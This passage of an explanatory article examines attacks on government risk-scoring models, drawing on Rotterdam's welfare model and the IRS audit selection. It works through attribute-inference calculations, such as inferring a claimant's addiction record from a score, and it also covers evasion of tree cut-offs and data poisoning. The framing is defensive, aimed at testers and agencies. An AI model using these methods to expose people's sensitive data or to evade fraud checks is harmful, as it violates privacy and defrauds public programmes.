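# Privacy and manipulation attacks on government risk-scoring systems

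## How government risk scores work and who could attack them

In government risk scoring, an agency uses a statistical model to decide which people, firms or tax returns to examine more closely. A welfare office or tax authority cannot investigate everyone, so the model gives each case a number, called a risk score, and officials start with the highest scores. The score may represent the chance of benefit fraud, an understated tax bill or reoffending. A model that sorts cases straight into classes, such as "investigate" and "do not investigate", is called a classifier. The difference is small in practice, because an agency can turn any scoring model into a classifier by picking a cut-off.

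Some attacks on these models try to extract personal data. The models are trained on real people's records, and parts of those records can leak through the model file, the scores or the explanations that accompany the scores. Other attacks try to change the decision, for instance by altering a claim so that it gets a lower score. Most published results come from tests on public research datasets, and success there doesn't show that an attack would work against a working welfare office.

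### From past investigations to a list of names

The Dutch city of Rotterdam ran one of the few government risk-scoring systems that outsiders have been able to examine in detail. In 2017, it introduced a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to select welfare recipients for investigation. After nearly two years of requests and negotiations, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, the source code and the city's own performance evaluations. The city also disclosed training data by mistake. Lighthouse Reports analysed the version of the model that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021.

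The training data describes people whom the city's staff had already investigated. It combines whatever the city's files held about each person with a label, "yes fraud" or "no fraud", based on the outcome of the investigation. The "yes fraud" label covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Figures from Lighthouse Reports for recipients under 27 imply a training set of roughly 12,700 people.

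Only people who have been investigated have a label, and some people are more likely to be investigated than others. Rotterdam chose some cases at random. Others came from anonymous tips, themed campaigns (such as one covering all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood) and the model's own earlier recommendations. About half the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. People under 27 made up almost 7 percent of the welfare population but only 0.4 percent of the training data, or 52 people. Testing such a model only on its training data therefore does not show how it performs on the actual welfare population.

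The model learns from these cases using decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about one person, such as whether the person is a woman or has lived at their address for more than two years. Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, which has a number. To build a tree, the software looks for the questions that best separate the labelled frauds from everyone else.

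One small tree predicts very little, and Rotterdam's trees had at most nine questions each. Gradient boosting gets round this by adding up many trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Rotterdam used 500 of them, so the score has this form:

score(x) = s( f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x) )

In this formula, x is all the data the city enters about one person, f₁(x) is the number on the leaf where that person ends up in the first tree, and s is a function that maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Nine questions in each of 500 trees makes at most 4,500 questions, each comparing one input with one exact cut-off. The score therefore moves in steps, which matters for both manipulation and privacy. For example, changing somebody's number of days at an address by a single day can shift the score if the change crosses a cut-off, but a change that crosses none leaves the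 score the same.

Random forests, the other common design, combine trees more simply. The software grows each tree separately, with some randomness, and averages the results. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used forests of 1,000 trees to predict tax evasion by Italian sole traders, from a database of about 19 million returns and 257,701 audits. At each split the software could choose from only 2.5 percent of the variables, and it could not split a group of fewer than 28 returns. Rules like the second one limit how finely a tree can divide its training data. This matters for privacy because a leaf based on one person's record reveals more about that person than a leaf that averages over dozens. The study was a research exercise on real tax records, so it should not count as evidence about a live system.

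Rotterdam's model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, counts of appointments with the welfare office, and caseworkers' subjective judgments, some of them about physical appearance. Many inputs constrain one another (a parent must have at least one child), and Lighthouse Reports counted more than 130 such rules. Age had the most weight, nearly three times that of the next input. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the official description of the system, says the algorithm did not process age. Lighthouse Reports' account is much stronger on this point, because its journalists had the model file and found that changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

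The city used the trained model to score and rank its roughly 30,000 current recipients. It treated the top tenth as high risk and referred them for investigation. That would be 3,000 people, but the city typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 a year, and Lighthouse Reports gives an average of about 1,000. Part of the gap probably comes from a rule, mentioned in the Algorithm Register, that excluded people who had recently been investigated. A municipal income consultant then interviewed each person under investigation and decided whether the benefit was lawful. Some cases ended with a check of bank statements, others with a home visit in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

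If the city ranks recipients and can carry out only 1,000 investigations, a recipient who manipulates their way out of the top 1,000 causes the person in place 1,001 to be investigated instead. Under a fixed cut-off, one recipient's manipulation doesn't push anyone else into an investigation.

According to Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was 50 percent better than picking people at random, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". A model that predicts fraud poorly can still threaten privacy, because its scores depend on age, language and debts and so carry information about them.

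The city rebuilt the model every year as new investigation results came in, and about 70 percent of the inputs stayed the same between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. Lighthouse Reports says Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, while the Algorithm Register lists February 2022 as the end date.

### A tax return passes through two models

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, works differently, which changes which attacks make sense. Since 1969 it has ranked individual returns with a formula known as DIF, and a higher DIF score means a stronger case for an audit. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes DIF as a supervised model, meaning one that learns from cases with known answers. The answers come from the National Research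 Program, in which examiners check a random sample of returns line by line. A random sample avoids the skew that Rotterdam had. To avoid this skew, Black, Elzayn and colleagues trained the experimental audit models in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) on about 71,900 of these random audits and excluded the 791,900 risk-selected audits of 2014.

Returns that DIF ranks highly go to a second model, which has replaced a manual screening step. The model uses no audit results. It is trained on nearly all individual returns for a tax year, excluding those with suspected identity theft. It predicts the amount on each line the taxpayer filled in and compares it with the amount reported. A bigger difference gives the line a higher risk score. An examiner receives the return with its three most suspicious issues and may ignore them or add others. The IRS runs the model about six times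 for each tax year as more returns arrive. A contractor wrote the code under IRS supervision, and the published audit redacts some of the training inputs.

The IRS also chooses returns to audit by methods other than DIF, so a taxpayer who gets an audit letter learns little about their score. About 29 percent of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal year 2023 started with a DIF score, according to TIGTA, and the share varies widely from year to year.

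Research on reoffending scores relies heavily on one dataset, which comes from a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial system from the US company Northpointe that scores defendants for the likelihood of a new offence. ProPublica's journalists compared its scores with whether defendants reoffended. According to Lighthouse Reports, they found that the system wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, while white defendants were almost twice as likely to get a low-risk label and then reoffend. The records behind that analysis have since become a standard test set. Researchers can't access Northpointe's own model, so those who attack "COMPAS" have usually trained a new model on these records and attacked that instead.

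### What is running in 2026

Rotterdam seems to have permanently stopped using its model. According to the Algorithm Register, the model is out of use, and the city looked into an improved version but gave up because it could not rule out that the inputs served as a proxy for origin.

The IRS, by contrast, is expanding its use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 126 active AI projects at the agency in June 2025, up from the 10 the IRS reported in 2022. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. In most of them, software produces a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit. Former IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told Money (2026) that the agency had begun to "deploy and scale AI for the purposes of tax enforcement".

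Outside firms are involved in much of this work. The Intercept (2026) reported that the IRS has paid the data company Palantir more than $130 million, and that the agency's criminal investigators have used a Palantir platform since 2018 to combine and analyse dozens of sensitive datasets. It is less clear whether Palantir also helps choose ordinary audits. The Star-Telegram, citing the trade publication Tax Notes, described a $1.8 million contract to test three case-selection models but could not establish whether the IRS was going ahead. FindLaw describes Palantir's audit-selection tool as part of a pilot.

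Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*. The department says that staff will always make the final choice of cases and that some of the model's criteria must stay secret. Governments elsewhere are still pursuing the kind of system that Rotterdam abandoned, but none has opened the model file of a newer system to outsiders as Rotterdam did with its own.

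### Attacks on confidentiality and attacks on the decision

Model inversion means working back from a model or its outputs to personal data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most things about a person and tries to infer a missing detail, such as whether she has had trouble with addiction. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover whole training records without needing to target a particular person.

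Membership inference reveals only whether a given person was in the training data. The harm depends on whose records the agency used. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had investigated, so membership reveals that the city once looked into someone for fraud. The IRS trains its line-by-line model on nearly everyone who files, so membership reveals little more than that a person filed a tax return.

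Attacks on the decision come in two forms, adversarial inputs and poisoning. An adversarial input is a case that someone has altered so that the model gives it a different score or class. For example, a claimant might delay registering a new address by a week because she has worked out that the model's decision trees have a cut-off there. Hiding a job to get more money doesn't quite fit the definition, because it is ordinary fraud that the claimant would commit even if no model existed. Poisoning happens earlier, and corrupts the data that the agency will use to train the next version of the model.

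Who can poison the training data also depends on the system's design. In Rotterdam, a poisoner would need to influence the outcomes of investigations. Someone who successfully hides fraud from investigators enters next year's training data with the label "no fraud", which slightly poisons the data even if nobody planned it. In the IRS model, every return is training data, but there are so many that a single return has little effect. A firm that prepares thousands of similar returns has more.

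What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can submit cases and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. With white-box access, they have the model file and can read every question, cut-off and leaf value in it. With this access, Lighthouse Reports tested for discrimination by making two copies of its dataset, changing everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and comparing each person's scores. An attacker who wants to infer someone's hidden attribute would start with the same operation.

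Authors use these terms differently. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris sort attacks into poisoning, inversion and evasion (their word for adversarial inputs), and add a grey-box level for attackers with partial knowledge. They assume that a white-box attacker has a copy of the training data. For government models, it is better to distinguish access to the model file from access to the training data, because agencies do. Rotterdam agreed to release its model but refused, on privacy grounds, to release the data.

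### Who is in a position to try

The threat model below covers six kinds of people who have contact with such a system. Most of them don't want to attack it, but the last column gives the motive a tester should plan for.

| Who | What they can see | What they already know | What they can change | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Whether an investigation letter comes; seldom the score | Their own life in full, but not how the agency codes it | What they report about income, household and address | To keep the benefit and avoid an investigation |
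| Tax preparer | Clients' returns, and which clients face an audit | Every line of each return, and the tax rules | Entries on many returns at once | Fewer audits and bigger refunds for clients |
| Caseworker | The person's file; sometimes the score or the flagged issues | Much of the input data, and often the person | Notes and assessments that serve as inputs; outcomes that become labels | Usually nothing improper; in a bad case money, a favour or gossip |
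| Contractor | Code and model file, often training data | How the model works; less about named people | Code, settings and training data | Payment for the work; for a rogue employee, data to sell |
| Information requester | Whatever the agency releases, up to the model file | Little about the people whom the model scores | Nothing | Public scrutiny; later readers of the files may want something else |
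| Organised fraud group | Which of many claims the agency pays, refuses or queries | Stolen names, birth dates and identity numbers | Whole claims, in other people's names | Money, before anyone checks |

A claimant is a much weaker black-box attacker than the one in research papers, who can generally submit many cases and see their exact scores. The model scored a welfare recipient in Rotterdam about once a year, and she could observe only whether she received an invitation. Even an invitation was ambiguous, because the city also invited people at random and as part of themed studies.

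Tax preparers see more, but not as much as one might expect. The IRS gives only general information about how it picks returns, to avoid helping taxpayers evade audits, according to *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026) from the accountants' group TXCPA. A preparer could try to infer the selection rules from clients' audits, but Black and colleagues put the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014 at 0.644 percent. At that rate, a preparer with 1,000 ordinary clients would see six or seven audits a year, some of them unrelated to a risk score. Only a very large firm, or many firms pooling their records, could learn much about a model this way, and the IRS retrains its newer model on each year's returns.

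Caseworkers deserve more attention than they usually get. In Rotterdam, they wrote some of the model's inputs, including estimates of how soon a person would find work and remarks on attitude, and investigators' findings became the labels for the next model, so staff influenced both the inputs and the labels. Agencies can limit what staff see. For example, the IRS uses a similar anomaly model on mid-sized corporations, and the employees who screen its output do not receive the scores, according to TIGTA. GAO also found two IRS projects that monitor staff activity on the agency's computer systems for signs of an insider threat, and another that monitors access to a warehouse of sensitive taxpayer data.

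Contractors often have white-box access from the start, since they may have written the model. GAO found that about 80 percent of the IRS's AI projects in June 2025 involved some contracting. A single employee of a contractor, or someone who breaks into the firm, could use that access to carry out an attack without the firm's involvement.

Information requesters usually have a legitimate purpose, but they may end up with the best access of anyone outside the agency. Agencies deploy machine learning models in a potentially hostile environment and also owe the public transparency and accountability, a conflict that the white paper *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government* (2020) pointed out early on. In practice, few requesters get much access. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model.

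Organised groups compensate for limited knowledge by filing many claims. Haywood Talcove of LexisNexis Risk Solutions told Boston 25 News' *Fraud expert warns Massachusetts is losing millions to overseas crime rings* that criminals abroad buy stolen personal data and use it to file claims at scale. His company sells its services to government agencies, so it has an interest in the matter. Each claim also serves as a query, because the group learns whether the agency pays. Groups also share what they learn. The GAO has opened a review of fraud guides that circulate online, according to IBTimes UK's *A Surge in 'Step-By-Step' Guides To Scam Government Benefits Online Prompts Federal*. The same article describes a woman who had worked as a loan officer at the Small Business Administration and later at the IRS, and who pleaded guilty after recruiting people on social media to submit fraudulent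 relief applications. Her case shows that one person can fit more than one row of the table.

An attacker's prior knowledge matters most in attribute inference, which in its standard form assumes that the attacker knows everything about the target except one item. For Rotterdam, that means knowing 314 inputs. A neighbour or former partner could know the target's age, children and languages, but would be unlikely to know the number of days with registered financial problems, the history of appointments, or what a caseworker once typed in the attitude field. An outsider would have to guess most of the record, and how well the attack would then work is an open question.

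An insider may well have the inputs. According to the Algorithm Register, the city used only its own files, from one system for benefits and one for getting people back to work, so an employee with access to both could assemble nearly the whole record. But that employee can usually read the item that an outsider has to infer. The insider worth testing for is someone with partial access, such as a person who can see the score and most of the fields but not the sensitive ones, or a contractor's analyst who works with records from which the agency has removed a column.

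### Known attacks on live systems

A single web search found no documented case of model inversion against a live government risk score, or of a machine-crafted claim or return meant to evade one. The search did not cover incident databases or news archives, so this is weak evidence that no such case exists.

A real attack might also never be discovered. An attacker who has the model file can run an inversion on their own computer, leaving no trace in the agency's logs. A successful evasion looks like an honest claim, so nobody investigates it and it is never labelled as false. Agencies may not monitor their models closely either. TIGTA found that the IRS had no established process for checking whether its newer audit models do better than the methods they replaced. Without such checks, an agency would struggle to notice that someone had learned to evade its models.

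Alternatively, these attacks may be rare because simpler ones work. Writing about business in general, Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations face little risk from machine-crafted attacks, and they cite a survey of the poisoning literature that marked no example as real-life. Their first real-world example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages without using an algorithm. They do consider fraud models likelier targets than most, because people who stand to gain deal with them directly. A group that can buy a stolen identity and file under it has little need to find the cut-offs in 500 trees as long as claims filed that way are still paid.

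## Inferring a person's hidden attribute from a score

A contractor's analyst may have every column of the welfare records except the one on addiction, which the model also uses as an input. If she can run the model and see the score the agency gave each person, she can use attribute inference to fill in the missing column, trying both possible entries for each person and checking which one produces that score.

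### The calculation

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker fills in a record with everything she knows about the target and leaves the hidden attribute blank.
2. She puts each possible value into the blank in turn and runs the model on each completed record.
3. She compares each output with what she has observed about the target, and works out how probable that observation would be if the value were correct.
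4. She multiplies this probability by how common the value is in the population, and picks the value with the highest product.

As a formula, the probability that the hidden attribute has the value v is:

P(v | k, o) = P(v) × L(o, f(v, k)) / Σᵤ P(u) × L(o, f(u, k))

k is the set of attributes the attacker knows, o is what she observed, and f(v, k) is the model's output on the completed record. P(v) is the share of the population with value v, often called the prior. L(o, f(v, k)) is the probability of observing o when the model's output is f(v, k). The denominator adds up the product in the numerator for every possible value u, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

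L depends on what the attacker has observed. If she has seen the exact score, L is 1 when the output matches it and 0 otherwise. If she has seen only that the agency flagged the person, L is the chance of a flag. In all the experiments described below, she has seen neither but knows the real outcome that the model predicts, such as the person's actual income. L then reflects how often the model predicts such outcomes correctly. For a fraud model, the real outcome is the result of an investigation. Someone who knows that result but not the score has weaker evidence than the analyst, so the experiments don't directly measure what a leaked score would reveal.

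If the attacker is also missing other attributes, she runs the model on every combination of the missing values, weights each combination by how common it is, and adds up the results for each value of the attribute she wants. Ten unknown yes-or-no fields give 1,024 combinations for each value, which a computer handles easily. With 300 unknown fields, she could only try a sample.

### A fictional welfare claimant

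Suppose the analyst knows every detail about a claimant except whether she has an addiction record. The model gives 0.61 if she has one and 0.42 if she does not. The agency's file shows a score of 0.61, so she has an addiction record. The prior makes no difference, because even if only one person in a thousand had such a record, the probability that she has none would still be zero.

Now suppose the attacker is a neighbour who knows only that the agency flagged the claimant for investigation. He can't compute her score, because he doesn't know most of her inputs, but he does have some general figures. About 10 percent of claimants like her have an addiction record. The agency flags 30 percent of those who have one and 8 percent of those who don't. He multiplies each flag rate by the share of people it applies to:

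- addiction record and flag: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030
- no addiction record and flag: 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072

The probability that she has an addiction record is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.072), or about 29 percent. The flag has almost tripled it from 10 percent, but "no record" is still the better guess. If the agency had not flagged her, the probability would have fallen only slightly, to about 8 percent. An attacker who always picks the more likely value would therefore answer "no record" for everyone, with or without access to the flags. The leak could still cause harm, because a malicious neighbour might spread a rumour on a 29 percent chance.

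The neighbour's weak result comes as much from what he doesn't know about the claimant as from the flag itself. If the agency flagged everyone above 0.5, the analyst could learn as much from the flag as from the score, because one of her two candidate scores is above the cut-off and the other is below it. For another claimant, with candidate scores of 0.30 and 0.45, she would learn nothing from the flag, because both scores are below the cut-off.

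Missing knowledge can weaken an exact score just as badly. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the claimant has registered debts, and the scores of 0.61 and 0.42 assume that she has none. A claimant with debts and no addiction record also happens to score 0.61. If 20 percent of claimants have debts, and debts are unrelated to addiction, the two explanations compare as follows:

- addiction record, no debts: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
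- debts, no addiction record: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

With one field unknown, the probability of an addiction record falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent, roughly what the neighbour inferred from the flag.

### The warfarin and decision-tree attacks

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) first used the method, on a model that predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, partly because of two genes. Researchers had built a linear regression, a weighted sum of inputs, that predicted the dose from age, height, weight, race, other medications and variants of the two genes. Fredrikson and colleagues rebuilt such a model from the records of 2,644 patients. Their attacker had the model, knew a patient's background and eventual stable dose, and tried to infer the patient's gene variants.

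Always guessing the most common variant of the gene VKORC1 is right 36 percent of the time. The attack was right up to 22 percentage points more often, only about 5 points worse than a model trained specifically to predict the variant from the same data. For the other gene, CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant is right 75 percent of the time. Neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better, so the failure probably comes from the data and not the attack.

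The attack on VKORC1 was also about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. Most of the 22 points therefore came from a general relationship between gene and dose, which lets an attacker use the model to infer the gene variant of anyone whose dose and background they know. A welfare agency can't assume that only the people in its training data are exposed.

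The 2014 attacker also needed published statistics on how common each value of each attribute was and how large the model's errors tended to be. She did not know how the attributes were related, so the calculation treated them as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may perform poorly where this assumption is far from true.

A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart studied decision trees, which are closer to what governments use, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They downloaded two trees that users had published on BigML, an online machine-learning service. One predicted how people like their steak and was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other predicted how happy people were in their marriages and was trained on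 the General Social Survey (GSS), a large US survey that also asked whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. The attacker tried to infer a person's answer to the embarrassing question in each survey.

With black-box access, the 2014 method produced many false accusations. On the GSS tree, about 60 percent of the people it identified as having watched such a film had said they had not. The new attack used white-box access, in particular the counts BigML stored in its tree files of how many training cases had followed each path to a leaf. The attacker finds the paths that someone with the target's known attributes could follow, then uses the counts to judge which value of the hidden attribute is more likely. Dividing these counts by the total also gives the model's confidence in a prediction, which is the "confidence information" in the title.

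The white-box attack produced no false positives on either tree, but it identified very few people. It found 21.1 percent of those who had admitted cheating, or about 12 people in a survey of 332. On the GSS, it found 0.7 percent of the roughly 3,000 people who had watched a pornographic film, or about 20 people. The attack fully exposed those 20 people's answers, but an accuracy figure for the whole dataset would hardly show it.

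The accuracy figures for the GSS also conflict. The paper gives 80.3 percent for the white-box attack and 82.0 percent for always answering "no". An attacker who never wrongly answers "yes" can't be less accurate than one who always answers "no" about the same people, so either at least one figure must be wrong or the two must come from different records.

### Two attacks under one name

The 2015 paper also used the name "model inversion" for a second attack, in which the attacker starts with a person's name and a facial-recognition model and produces a recognisable picture of the person's face. Since then, authors have defined the term differently but have seldom argued about it openly. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* applies it to recreating either training data or sensitive attributes. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, defines it as abusing access to a model to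 infer information about the training data. Taken literally, that definition excludes an attack on a current welfare recipient whose record was never in the training data.

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, call both attacks "model inversion" but argue that they have different causes. A reconstructed face only has to look typical of its class, so any model that has learned its classes well is exposed, whereas attribute inference has to get a particular person's value right. In one of their experiments, the model was better at recognising low earners than high earners, yet the attack on marital status worked far better on high earners. Someone who reads that a government model has passed a "model inversion test" therefore needs to know which of the two attacks the testers tried.

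### Attacks that need no population statistics

In 2022, Mehnaz and colleagues published two new attacks that don't require the attacker to know how common the hidden attribute is. Both rely on the idea that a model is more likely to be right about a person, and more confident, when the record contains the person's true attributes, because that record was in its training data.

The confidence-score attack needs the model's predicted class, its confidence in that class, the target's other attributes and the target's real outcome. The attacker tries each value of the hidden attribute and applies one of three rules:

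- If only one value leads the model to the correct outcome, she picks that value.
- If several values do, she picks the one for which the model is most confident.
- If none does, she picks the one for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

The first rule can give odd results, as the fictional claimant shows. Suppose the agency once investigated her and found no fraud, and that the model predicts fraud above 0.5. The model scores her at 0.61 with an addiction record, which wrongly predicts fraud, and at 0.42 without one, which is correct. The attacker therefore concludes that she has no addiction record. If the investigators had found fraud, the attacker would have concluded that she has one. The rule reverses the association the model has learned between addiction and fraud, inferring one person's addiction record from whether investigators found fraud, even though she may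 well be an exception.

The label-only attack works without confidence values. The attacker queries the model about many people, trying each possible value of the hidden attribute, and keeps the people for whom exactly one value makes the model predict the correct outcome. She labels each of them with that value, though some labels will be wrong, and trains a second model to predict the hidden attribute from the other attributes and the real outcome. She then applies the second model to everybody. This attack requires much more of the attacker, who must hold the other attributes and real outcomes of a large group of people. On the GSS it took 30,470 queries. An analyst with a nearly complete copy of the agency's data could do this, but a claimant could not.

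Mehnaz and colleagues tested both attacks on decision trees and neural networks. The GSS training data had 15,235 records, and 19.8 percent of the people in it had watched a pornographic film. The second dataset, Adult, comes from the US census. Its models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the hidden attribute was marital status. Of the 35,222 people in the training data, 47.9 percent were married.

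In the results below, precision is the share of "yes" (or "married") guesses that were correct, and recall is the share of actual "yes" cases that the attack found. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Dataset and model | Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, decision tree | Confidence-score | 61% | 25% | 49% | 0.11 |
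| GSS, decision tree | Label-only | 48% | 21% | 59% | 0.04 |
| GSS, neural network | Confidence-score | 61% | 23% | 40% | 0.05 |
| GSS, neural network | Label-only | 61% | 23% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Adult, decision tree | Confidence-score | 70% | 86% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Adult, decision tree | Label-only | 70% | 86% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Adult, neural network | Confidence-score | 70% | 86% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Adult, neural network | Label-only | 70% | 86% | 45% | 0.44 |

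The attacks on the GSS data are close to useless, because always answering "no" would be right 80 percent of the time and the label-only attack on the decision tree is only slightly more accurate than random guessing. On the Adult data, both attacks are much more accurate than always answering "single", which would be right 52 percent of the time.

The Adult result is less impressive than it looks, though. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the label-only attack on the decision tree guessed "married" for all but 64 of 8,773. Among the 26,449 who earned less, it guessed "married" for only 62. On the neural network, its results match the rule "married if income is above $50,000" exactly, with 7,565 correct "married" guesses and 1,208 wrong ones. The attacker already knew each person's income, so after tens of thousands of queries she had learned a rule that anyone with a table of income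 and marital status could have written down. (How to measure what an attacker could guess without the model is the subject of the next section.)

The same rule explains why the label-only attack on the Adult decision tree performed no worse when Mehnaz and colleagues hid up to nine further attributes from it. They take this result as a sign that the attack is practical in the real world, where attackers seldom know everything. But income accounted for 90.4 percent of the importance in the second model, so the attack hardly used the nine attributes even when it had them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attack on a welfare model would work if the attacker lacked most of the model's inputs.

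The label-only attack on the neural network also guessed marital status correctly for 85.9 percent of women and 62.4 percent of men. Since the attack amounts to the income rule, this gap reflects how closely income tracks marriage for each sex in the data. Women are still more exposed to the attack, which an average over everyone would hide.

In the steak survey, the hidden attribute was age, in four groups, and the most common group made up 28 percent of the 331 people. The confidence-score attack was right for 47 percent of them. Guesses were right for 96 percent of the 75 people to whom the first rule applied. The tree predicted the steak preferences of its own training cases with 96 percent accuracy, which strongly suggests that it had memorised individuals. A government model whose leaves average over dozens of people should reveal less this way.

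### Finding the most exposed people

Later work has shifted from measuring average success to identifying who is most exposed. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) first examined why the attacks work on some data and fail on other data. They drew 19 training sets from each of two large datasets, one from the US census and one of Texas hospital records, and varied how strongly the hidden attribute correlated with the outcome. Both of the 2022 attacks became more accurate as the correlation got stronger. When they raised the correlation among women and lowered it among men, women became easier to attack and men harder.

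An attacker can't measure this correlation directly, because she doesn't know anyone's hidden attribute. Kabir and colleagues estimate it from the model's confidence. The attacker queries the model on each record with both values of the attribute, such as "married" and "single", and keeps the records for which the model predicts the correct outcome both times. In a group where marriage and income are closely correlated, the model is more confident about high earners when the attribute is set to "married" and about low earners when it is set to "single". A wider gap between these two patterns means the group is more exposed, so the attacker ranks the groups by this gap and attacks only those at the top.

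On the census data, the confidence-score attack correctly inferred the hidden attribute for 62.6 percent of all people and 73.3 percent of the most exposed 5 percent. On the Adult dataset, its accuracy rose from 70 percent for everyone to 81.6 percent for the 10 percent of people in the most exposed occupations. When the attacker chose the 10 percent by type of employer, race and sex as well as occupation, accuracy reached 86.7 percent. On the hospital data, the attack correctly inferred the patient's sex for everyone in the most exposed 1 percent.

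The Adult figures are the most useful of these because Kabir and colleagues used that dataset as it was. For the census and hospital tests, they selected the records so that each group had a different correlation, from 0 up to 0.50 in the census data, which guaranteed that some groups would be much easier to attack than others. The 100 percent figure also deserves caution, because accuracy on the most exposed 5 percent of the same hospital data was only 68 percent. All three tests used neural networks, so they don't show how well the method would work on the boosted trees used in a system like Rotterdam's.

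Even so, the finding means that a good test measures attack accuracy for each group as well as on average. An agency that reports only the average may miss a small group about whom the model reveals a lot, and the people in that group may well be those with the most to lose. A tester inside the agency has the true values, so she can run the attack and break down the results by group.

### Conditions for success against a government score

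The published attacks used datasets with 14 attributes or fewer. Mehnaz and colleagues say they chose small datasets deliberately. They argue that attribute inference "is not a realistic threat when a dataset has a lot of attributes", because each attribute then has little effect on the prediction. If they are right, Rotterdam's model, which had 315 inputs, should have been fairly safe from this attack.

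That reassurance holds for an outsider who has to guess most of the inputs, since many combinations could produce the same score. It is much weaker for an analyst who has every input but one. If she has the exact score, the hidden attribute doesn't need to have a large effect. She can identify its value as surely from a shift between 0.612 and 0.608 as from one between 0.61 and 0.42. Real files also contain overlapping fields. Mehnaz and colleagues had to delete a "relationship" field from the Adult dataset because it included the values "husband" and "wife", which would have revealed marital status without any model. An agency that removes a sensitive column should look for such fields before it addresses inference from scores.

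**Precise outputs.** The attacker needs more decimal places to detect a smaller shift in the score. Rounding to two decimals would hide the difference between 0.612 and 0.608, and showing only a flag hides every difference that doesn't cross the cut-off. Withholding scores from claimants doesn't help if caseworkers or contractors can still see them at full precision.

For this attack to work, the hidden attribute must be an input to the model, so that the attacker can vary it, and changing it must change the score of the person in question. In a model made of decision trees, the same change can move one person's score and leave another's unchanged, depending on whether the trees test the attribute on the paths each person follows. An average effect, such as the one Lighthouse Reports measured for age, therefore doesn't show how many individuals are exposed.

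Standard measures of how much a model relies on each input are also a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. The pornography question had an importance of 7.3 percent in the GSS tree, and marital status had a similar 9.6 percent in the Adult tree, yet only one of the two attacks nearly failed. Mehnaz and colleagues cite how common each attribute was as a likely reason, and the later experiments suggest that an attribute's correlation with the outcome also matters.

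Anyone with white-box access and a set of real records can run a more direct test. For each person, the tester runs the model once with every value of the sensitive attribute and rounds the results to the precision that a given user of the system can see. If the results differ, a user who knows the person's other inputs could rule out at least one value. The share of people whose results differ is the share exposed to the best-informed attacker. The tester would need to repeat the test for each sensitive attribute and each kind of user.

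## Checking an inference against what could be guessed without the model

In a group of 1,000 claimants, 100 have an addiction record. Someone who answers "no" for every claimant is right 90 percent of the time without knowing anything about any of them. An attacker who answers "yes" for everyone the agency flags and "no" for everyone else is right less often. With the flag rates from the earlier example (30 percent for people with a record and 8 percent for people without one), the agency flags 102 people, 30 of whom have a record, so the attacker is right about 858 people, or 85.8 percent.

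She is right less often than someone who knows nothing, even though a flag almost triples the chance that a person has a record. A raw success rate can therefore make a leak look harmless. It can also overstate the danger of a harmless model, because an attacker who is right 90 percent of the time may be answering "no" in every case.

A tester needs to know how well someone could guess the attribute from population statistics alone. This is called the imputation baseline, after the statistical practice of filling in missing values. The weakest version uses only the most common value, and stronger versions use whatever else the attacker knows about the person. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of guessing the sex of construction workers. If half the people in a dataset are men, the weak baseline is 50 percent. But if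 98 percent of the construction workers are men, guessing "male" for each of them is right 98 percent of the time, so an attack that is 98 percent accurate on them has revealed nothing private.

### Attacks compared with imputation

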